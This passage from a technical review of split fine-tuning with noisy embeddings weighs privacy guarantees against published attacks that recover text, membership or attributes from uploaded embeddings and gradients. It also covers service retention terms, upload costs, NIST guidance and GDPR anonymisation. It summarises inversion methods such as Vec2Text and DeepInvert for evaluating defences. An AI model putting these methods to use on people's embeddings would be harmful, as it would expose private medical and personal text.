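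A provider can test more directly whether the clinic holds a certain message by computing the message's clean embedding and looking for an upload that points the same way. A match adds 1 to the dot product of the two vectors. With noise of 1.2 per coordinate, the noise alone typically pushes the highest dot product among 10,000 uploads to about 4.6, so the match would be lost among the false alarms.

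### The first results, from 2023

Du and colleagues ran attacks in both of their 2023 studies, the sentence-embedding study and *DP-Forward*. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Defence | Membership (guessing: 50) | Film genre | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65–66 | 66–69 | 100 |
| Metric LDP on sentence embeddings, ε = 8 | 51–54 | 28 | – |
| DP-Forward, central ε of about 8 | 49–51, noise at the final output | 28 | 12–25, noise at the input |
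| DP-SGD, central ε of about 8 | 58 | 54 | 100 |

The membership attacker sees only the model's output probabilities and guesses that a text was in the training set if the model is confident enough about that text. In the sentence-embedding study, the attacker's success rate rises from about 50% at a metric ε of 1 to 55% at 12. Taken at face value, the 58% success rate against DP-SGD implies only that the central ε is at least 0.3, a lower bound far below the stated 8.

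These rates are hard to interpret, however, because *DP-Forward* (Du et al.) randomly dropped or replaced tokens in the texts from outside the training set to make the attack easier. The attack therefore partly measures whether the model is less confident about damaged sentences, and the 66% rate may overstate how much the undefended model reveals about its training set. The rates also have a margin of error of about three points because they come from 872 texts.

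For attribute inference, the attacker trained a small neural network on IMDb reviews to predict a film's genre from the embedding of a review, then used it to classify about 3,300 SST-2 reviews. With noise, the network predicted "action" for almost every review, so its accuracy was 27.6%, the share of action films. This attacker did know the mechanism, since it trained the network on embeddings with the same kind of noise.

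The result is plausible, because a client part trained on sentiment leaves little of the embedding's length for genre. But the share of correct guesses is a crude measure of what an attacker learns. If an embedding raised the probability of "horror" from 10% to 20%, the network would still answer "action" and the score would not change. The result is also weak evidence about traits related to the label. If most urgent messages are about the heart, training the model to detect urgency also makes heart problems easier to detect.

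The largest reported drop in attack success, 88 points, is for inversion. Du and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour search and a more general method that adjusts a guessed text until its embedding matches. Both recovered all the tokens from clean embeddings and between 12% and 25% from noisy ones. But in this test they added the noise at the input layer, and the models learned very little with noise there. The paper reports no inversion results for noise at deeper positions, where the models were much more accurate.

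DP-SGD adds noise only to the weight updates during training, so it does not prevent inversion. The finished model computes the embedding of a new message without noise, and a nearest-neighbour search works as well as before. The genre attack became less accurate, which Du and colleagues attribute to the embeddings of a DP-SGD model losing some useful information.

### Inverting a single sentence vector

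The sentence-embedding study describes an inversion attack but gives no recovery rates. Du and colleagues instead cite earlier work in which recovery from deep layers was close to zero even without noise.

Attacks have since improved a great deal. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) traces the progress from attacks that recovered partial keywords and unordered sets of words in 2020 to Vec2Text in 2023. Vec2Text guesses a text, embeds it, and revises the guess after comparing its embedding with the target. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted Vec2Text to commercial embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, slightly longer than the chest-pain message. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embeddings without added noise, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general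 ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and spaces at the start and end.

Commercial embedding models have to preserve a text's content to make it searchable. A BERT model fine-tuned for sentiment probably keeps less of that content, but it is no longer safe to assume that a single vector per message hides the words if no noise is added.

Uploads with one vector per token give an attacker more information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that an attacker can then recover the text one position at a time.

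### Attackers that learn the defence

The nearest-neighbour search in *DP-Forward* treats every token in the vocabulary as equally likely. If the noise leaves "pain", "paint" and "rain" equally close to the uploaded vector, the search picks one at random. An attacker who had already recovered "Chest" and used a language model would pick "pain". Because the mechanism is usually public, an attacker can also simulate the defence on public text and learn from the results.

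The attacker in *DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) passes public text through its own simulation of the defence to get pairs of known tokens and protected embeddings for training. The simulation never quite matches the real defence, so the attacker also trains on the customer's uploads without knowing their text. It learns to make the same prediction whether or not parts of an embedding are hidden.

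Tests of the new attack covered nine defences, including *DP-Forward*, on five tasks. The main result is for ObfusLM, a 2025 defence that secretly reorders the vocabulary and mixes the embeddings of similar tokens. At a stated ε of 0.1, the new attack recovered 73.5% of the tokens in SST-2 reviews, while the best earlier attack recovered 26.2%. On medical questions with Llama-3 8B at a stated ε of 1, it recovered 80.4% of all tokens and 76.9% of the sensitive ones.

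Even these figures understate the leak, because they count only exact matches. In one example, the attack recovered "movie" in place of "film" and "grim" in place of "serious". In a medical example, it recovered the patient's age, sex and emergency department visit, but changed a major depressive disorder to a minor one.

Under plain LDP at ε = 0.1, seeing an upload could raise an attacker's odds for any candidate text by at most 11%, so the attacker could do little better than guess. ObfusLM's ε of 0.1 therefore can't be a plain LDP guarantee for the text. Huang and colleagues note that such defences often use relaxed or informal versions of differential privacy.

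Some defences that add noise to embeddings limited text recovery and preserved accuracy when the model only had to classify whole sentences. When the model had to generate text or label individual tokens, the attack recovered text despite every defence that kept the model useful. The accuracy results showed the same divide between classification and generation.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, attacked sentence embeddings that had Gaussian noise added. Vec2Text does badly on these because both the target and the embedding of its guess contain noise, so it revises the guess to match the noise. Their attack first estimates the clean embedding, using a network trained only on noisy examples. This raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap, by 154% compared with Vec2Text.

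The clinic's provider would have an easier task in one respect, because it owns the client part and can compute clean embeddings of its guesses and train on clean examples. Keeping the noise level secret would not help the clinic. At σ = 1.2, nearly all of an upload's norm comes from the noise, so the provider can estimate σ to within about 3% from a single upload.

But the noise in this experiment was 0.01 per coordinate, 120 times smaller than the clinic's. For embeddings of length 1, that corresponds to a plain ε of about 21,000. In the simple model used earlier, the best estimate of the clean embedding multiplies the noisy vector by 0.93 at this noise level and by 0.0009 at the clinic's σ = 1.2. The attack shows that a small amount of noise gives little protection, but it does not show that noise chosen for a single-digit ε fails.

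### Attacks on uploads and gradients

The discussion of labels covered the gradient attacks in *DualGuard*, a study by Liu and colleagues. The study also tested attacks on the uploaded vectors. The customer again held the first and last layers, and each of the three models was trained on four text-generation tasks.

The table shows their results averaged over the twelve combinations of model and task. The attack columns give the overlap between the recovered text and the original, from 0 to 100. The last column gives a score for the fine-tuned model's answers, calculated in the same way.

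| Defence | Inverting the uploads | Matching the gradients | Both combined | Adding public final layers | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 86 | 79 | 79 | 82 |
| DP-Forward | 17 | 81 | 56 | 65 | 68 |
| Metric LDP on tokens | 43 | 75 | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| Noise on gradients | 84 | 1 | 7 | 67 | 78 |
| DualGuard | 2 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 79 |

DP-Forward's noise on the uploads reduces the success of inversion attacks from 83 to 17, but an attacker can choose whichever method works best. Against DP-Forward, the best attack in each of the twelve settings still averages 83, compared with 90 without a defence. For this small gain in privacy, the model's answers score 13 points lower.

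The attack with public final layers needs no gradients, because the provider can decode its own results with a copy of those layers. This weakness led Jin and colleagues to reject random noise as a defence.

In tests on mental-health conversations, this attack recovered more text as fine-tuning progressed, with or without noise. Adding Gaussian noise to the uploads lowered its score from about 0.7 to between 0.28 and 0.47, where 1 means complete recovery. The strongest attack still scored at least 0.95.

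On short banking requests, the attack with the final layers scored 0.12 against an undefended 3-billion-parameter model, while the strongest attack scored 0.999. Testing only the weaker attack would have wrongly suggested that the customer hardly needed a defence.

Liu and colleagues propose DualGuard, which retrains the customer's layers before fine-tuning so that they differ from the public version. It has by far the best results in the table but no formal guarantee. Liu and colleagues trained their inversion attack on the original layers and say this is why the attack fails, so the results do not show how DualGuard would do against an attacker that adapted to the change.

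### VFLAIR-LLM: nine defences under the same attacks

Most researchers choose their own attacks, which makes their defences hard to compare. *VFLAIR-LLM* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defences against five attacks in one system. Three of the attacks invert embeddings and two infer labels from gradients. The provider knows all the model's weights but by default has no texts similar to the customer's.

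A single score combines the attack's success and the model's accuracy. A score of 1 means that the attacker learns nothing and the model loses no accuracy. The score was used to rank 19 settings of the four defences that work on both embeddings and gradients, for SST-2 with BERT. A method that trains the model to discard information the task does not need took the first six places. Adversarial training, in which the model learns to defeat a simulated attacker, took the next five. Noise at ε = 50 came 12th and noise at ε = 500 came last. These positions were the same on CoLA, a task about whether sentences are grammatical.

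On SST-2, noise scored 0.86 against inversion at ε = 50 and 0.62 at ε = 500. If the noise did not reduce accuracy, these scores would mean that attackers recovered roughly 24% and 88% of the text.

Learned defences rank higher, but the ranking doesn't measure how well they would resist attacks outside the benchmark. A defence trained against one simulated attacker may fail against another. Noise provides a formal guarantee against all attackers, but at ε = 50 that guarantee is too weak to matter, so the evidence that noise protects privacy also comes from testing it against attacks.

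Gu and colleagues also varied the client part from two to five layers. More layers gave a better balance between privacy and accuracy, especially with noise. Noise reduced accuracy less when it was present during training than when it was added only afterward.

### Why large epsilons can go with weak attacks

Papers often report an ε too large to guarantee much privacy, alongside an attack that recovers almost nothing. Either the bound is loose and the data are safer than ε implies, or the attack is weak and a stronger one would recover more.

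For Gaussian noise on a single embedding, we can calculate the best possible attacker's success rate. Suppose the provider knows that the clinic's message is one of 10,000 equally likely candidates, whose embeddings all have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. A pure guarantee of ε = 8 would let the provider raise the probability of the right one from 0.01% to 23%. With the clinic's noise of 1.2 per coordinate, the best possible attacker would pick the right message only about 0.2% of the time. The accuracy figures in *DP-Forward* suggest that its noise was half as large, which would raise the rate to about 2%.

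In this case, the bound is loose. No future attack can do better with that single upload and those candidates. The provider may still learn something coarser, such as whether the message is urgent, because it only has to choose between two groups, whose embeddings may lie far apart.

Yoon and colleagues attacked their own method, which uploads many vectors under a large privacy budget. The method adds noise to each average of four token vectors at a metric ε of 75. Their attacker revised a guessed text over up to ten rounds to bring its vectors closer to the uploaded ones, but recovered no meaningful wording.

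A similar calculation leads to the opposite conclusion. Their encoder produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, so the noise is about 0.43 in each direction. A patient description of 106 tokens gives 27 vectors, and an attacker can combine the evidence from all of them. Suppose each vector has length 1 before the noise, and vectors from different descriptions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The best attacker with a list of 10,000 candidate descriptions would then pick the right one more than 90% of the time. Choosing from a list is easier than reconstructing a text from nothing, but the upload clearly contains enough information to identify the patient's description, even though their attack failed to extract it.

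A customer can use the same calculation to judge a failed attack on noisy embeddings. If even the best attacker would do badly, the failure is reassuring. Otherwise, a better attack might still succeed.

The provider can also keep the uploads until attacks improve. ObfusLM appeared in 2025, and an attack that recovers 73.5% of its tokens followed in August 2026. A provider that had stored uploads from 2025 could have run the new attack on them.

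## What hosted services allow, and what the method costs

How long a provider can wait for a better attack depends partly on how long it keeps the upload. Customers today upload ordinary text, and retention terms for it vary considerably.

### What the fine-tuning services accept and keep

As of November 2026, OpenAI keeps training files and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them, although customers can set an expiry date for a file. The 30-day limit that Liu and colleagues mention in *PrivTune* applies to OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, not to training files. Approved customers can turn on "zero data retention" for many kinds of request, but not for fine-tuning.

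OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. The clinic is a new customer, so it can no longer get access. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers fine-tuning through Bedrock, its model-hosting service, which reads a text file of examples from the customer's cloud storage. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* states that Bedrock stores none of the training data once the job has finished. It also states that a fine-tuned model can repeat some of that data, and advises customers to filter out confidential material first. Deleting the file therefore doesn't remove everything the provider holds. Training on noisy embeddings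 reduces this risk, because training is post-processing and the model can repeat only the information that remains after the noise is added.

Google's service also takes a text file with one example per line. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Google promises not to train its own models on customer data without permission. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* gives retention periods for logged prompts and cached data but none for tuning datasets.

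Two newer services give customers more control over the training steps, as split fine-tuning does, but both still receive the text as token IDs. Thinking Machines Lab's *API Reference* for its training service, Tinker, lists images and token IDs as inputs. A token ID is a token's position in the vocabulary, so a list of IDs reveals as much as the text itself. Fireworks AI also takes token IDs, then returns each token's log-probability to a loss function that the customer writes. This step resembles the output half of the split fine-tuning protocol.

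None of these five companies documents a way to fine-tune on noisy embeddings or to obtain the first layers of a proprietary model for that purpose. PrivTune and Split-and-Privatize are research systems, not products. A provider could still offer the method under a private contract, but there is no documented deployment.

Customers can send altered text to these services today, including synthetic messages, text with substituted words, and the output of the version of Split-and-Privatize that turns each noisy vector back into a real token.

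### Open models that accept embeddings

Software for running open models allows more. vLLM, a widely used open-source example, accepts a matrix of embeddings, with one row per token, in place of text. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains that a chat request can mix text and embeddings, so a customer could send its instructions as text and only the patient's message as embeddings. The privacy budget then has to cover only the message.

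The feature supports running a trained model but not training one. It is off by default, and vLLM warns hosts to enable it only for trusted users because a matrix of the wrong shape may crash the program. A public service would need to check every upload before using it.

NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* presents the same feature as a way to keep sensitive prompts private. Its example looks up each token in Llama-3.1 8B's embedding table and sends the vectors without noise, so anyone with the same table can recover the text. The design also includes a proxy that can convert text into embeddings, so whoever runs the proxy may see the text. The software would also work with noisy vectors, but the customer has to add the noise.

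A company that hosts open models would therefore need to add a training interface that accepts the same matrices. A customer with enough technical skill could instead rent a server, install the later layers of an open model on it, and train them on noisy embeddings. This only makes sense if the model is too large for the customer's own machines, since otherwise the customer could train it there without noise.

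### The size of the upload

Llama-3 8B has embeddings of 4,096 numbers. In 16-bit precision, each number takes two bytes, so a message of 128 tokens becomes 128 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 1 MB. The same message takes about half a kilobyte as text. For the clinic's 10,000 messages, assuming they are all this long, the totals are:

| What the customer uploads | One message | 10,000 messages | Fresh noise in each of three epochs |
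|---|---|---|---|
| Text or token IDs | 0.5 KB | 5 MB | 15 MB |
| Token embeddings | 1 MB | 10.5 GB | 31 GB |
| Sentence embedding, 4,096 numbers | 8 KB | 82 MB | 246 MB |
| Sentence embedding, 16 numbers | 32 bytes | 0.3 MB | 1 MB |

The token embeddings are about 2,000 times as large as the text, but at 10.5 GB they are still manageable. Uploading them takes 14 minutes at 100 megabits per second. The base64 encoding that vLLM uses for matrices would add a third to both the size and the upload time.

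The customer can shrink the upload by sending the noisy numbers at lower precision. With noise of 1.2 per coordinate, nearly every number lies between −6 and 6. Dividing that range into 256 steps halves the upload to one byte per number and adds a rounding error of about 0.014, which is negligible next to the noise. Rounding after the noise is added is post-processing, so the privacy guarantee stays the same.

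Training requires more data transfer if the customer keeps the labels, because the provider and customer then exchange data in every epoch. Suppose the customer runs only the final layer of a model that generates text. For each message, the provider sends a 1 MB matrix of outputs and receives a gradient of the same size. Over three epochs, this adds 63 GB to the original upload. If the provider also runs the final layer, it must send a score for each of Llama-3's roughly 128,000 vocabulary entries at every position. Each matrix is then 31 times as large, and the total is about 2 TB.

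### Computing power and the provider's weights

The customer does little of the computing. Llama-3 8B's embedding table takes about 1 GB of memory, and looking up vectors in it needs almost no calculation. Each of the 32 layers adds roughly 0.2 billion parameters. A graphics card that sustains 50 trillion operations per second could run all 10,000 messages through one layer in about 11 seconds, and through the whole model in about six minutes. Training the client part would roughly triple the work per epoch. After training, the customer also has to run the client part on every new message.

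For a proprietary model, the harder problem is how much of the model the provider must share with customers. A customer that uploads token embeddings needs only the embedding table, which holds about 6.5% of Llama-3 8B's parameters. A customer that uses the model to compute sentence embeddings needs nearly all the weights, while one that uses a separate open encoder like Yoon and colleagues' needs none.

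### GuardedTuning: five measures for one design

Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) argue in *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* that a single measure can't capture these trade-offs. They score each design on the accuracy of the tuned model, the privacy of the training data, the privacy of the texts the model later processes, the secrecy of the provider's model, and the amount of data sent.

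They apply the scores to three designs of their own, called GuardedTuning:

- In the *online* design, the customer holds the first and last few layers and exchanges activations and gradients with the provider.
- In the *gradient-free* design, the customer trains only the last layers, so it never has to send a gradient back.
- In the *offline* design, the provider also gives the customer an "emulator", a shortened copy of the middle of the model. All training takes place on the customer's machines, and the provider's full middle layers are used only afterwards.

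The table gives results for OPT-6.7B, an open model with 32 layers. Accuracy and text recovery are averages over four question-answering tasks. Text recovery measures how much of the original wording an attacker reconstructed in the correct order, where 100 is a perfect match. Offsite tuning is an older method that resembles the offline design but sends plain text to the provider when the model is in use.

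| Design | Accuracy (%) | Recovered in training | Recovered in use | Layers the customer holds | Data sent, smallest and largest task (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 44.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Split fine-tuning, no defence | 53.8 | 89 | 87 | 6 | 30–656 |
| Offsite tuning | 52.4 | Nothing sent | 100 | 20 | 22 |
| Online | 52.8 | 40 | 32 | 6 | 11–173 |
| Gradient-free | 51.5 | 37 | 36 | 6 | 8–89 |
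| Offline | 51.9 | Nothing sent | 30 | 20 | 17 |

The offline design protects the training data best, and its data traffic does not grow with the dataset, because the provider sends the emulator only once. But the provider has to give the customer many of the model's weights. Shi and colleagues make the emulator by dropping layers from the original model, so the customer receives 20 of its 32 layers. They leave the risk from the emulator to future work.

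The paper's headline figure, a loss of under 1.5 points in almost all cases, describes the online design well. The gradient-free design loses more, between 1.2 and 4.3 points compared with undefended split fine-tuning across the two models studied. The paper also reports a 73.7% saving in data sent, which comes from rounding most numbers to 8 bits. The undefended version seems to have used 32 bits, so the saving would be a little under half compared with ordinary 16-bit numbers.

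GuardedTuning adds no random noise and has no ε. Its protection comes from rounding the activations and, where the first layers are trained, from a penalty that makes the activations depend less on the input. Both are deterministic once training ends, so the only evidence for privacy comes from tests against two related attacks, which still recovered a fair amount of text. An attacker that trained on rounded activations might recover more. The five measures are more useful than the particular designs because they also apply to noisy embeddings.

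### NIST's guidance on privacy claims

A customer who buys a product of this kind will have to judge the vendor's claims. The US standards institute NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. NIST published the final version of Near and Darais's guidelines on such claims in March 2025, replacing the 2023 draft.

The guidelines arrange the things to check as a pyramid. Nextgov's *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy* (2023) describes the draft version, which has ε at the top, the algorithms and their correctness in the middle, and security, data collection and whom to trust at the base. A weakness lower down can undermine a good ε. For noisy embeddings, a wrong sensitivity or a residual connection that carries clean data past the noise would be a failure in the middle. Client software that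 the provider wrote and nobody else inspected would be a weakness at the base.

In slides on the draft, Near and Darais also list common hazards. One is that differential privacy doesn't necessarily protect stored data if someone breaks into the server. Local noise removes this hazard on the provider's side, but the clinic's own files are as exposed as before. Another hazard is that noise affects small groups more. If only 50 of the clinic's 10,000 messages are in Portuguese, the model has far fewer examples to average out the noise and will probably sort those messages less accurately.

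### Whether the upload is personal data in Europe

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. Whether noisy embeddings count as personal data may depend on whether the customer or the provider holds them. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026) write in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* that the ruling left organisations unsure how to apply it.

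The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, responded in July 2026 with a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data is anonymous if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person, and the same data can be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. The consultation closed on October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

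On this approach, the upload almost certainly remains personal data for the clinic, which holds the original messages and can match each one to its embedding. Whether it is personal data for the provider depends on what the provider could realistically find out. *The EDPB's anonymisation standard*, by the law firm William Fry, sets out two of the draft's criteria. Nobody should be able to link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset, and nobody should be able to draw a specific and meaningful inference from it. Data that fails a criterion needs further analysis but is not automatically personal.

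These criteria are closer to attack experiments than to ε. By the previous section's calculations, a provider could hardly ever link a single embedding with the clinic's noise to the right message. It could probably link the many vectors per patient in Yoon and colleagues' method if it had the candidate descriptions. Timestamps or file names sent with the embeddings could make linking easy, however strong the noise.

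The inference criterion is harder to apply. The provider can run the finished model on the uploads and predict which messages were urgent. That may be a meaningful inference, but it concerns a patient the provider can't name. The court case was about pseudonymised records, and it is still unclear how a regulator would treat noisy embeddings. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* notes that a proposed EU reform would write parts of the ruling into the definition of personal data, a change the EDPB opposes.

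Until this is settled, the clinic would be safer treating the upload as personal data. Doing so mostly means having a data processing agreement with the provider, which some services already include in their standard terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) includes one for Tinker.
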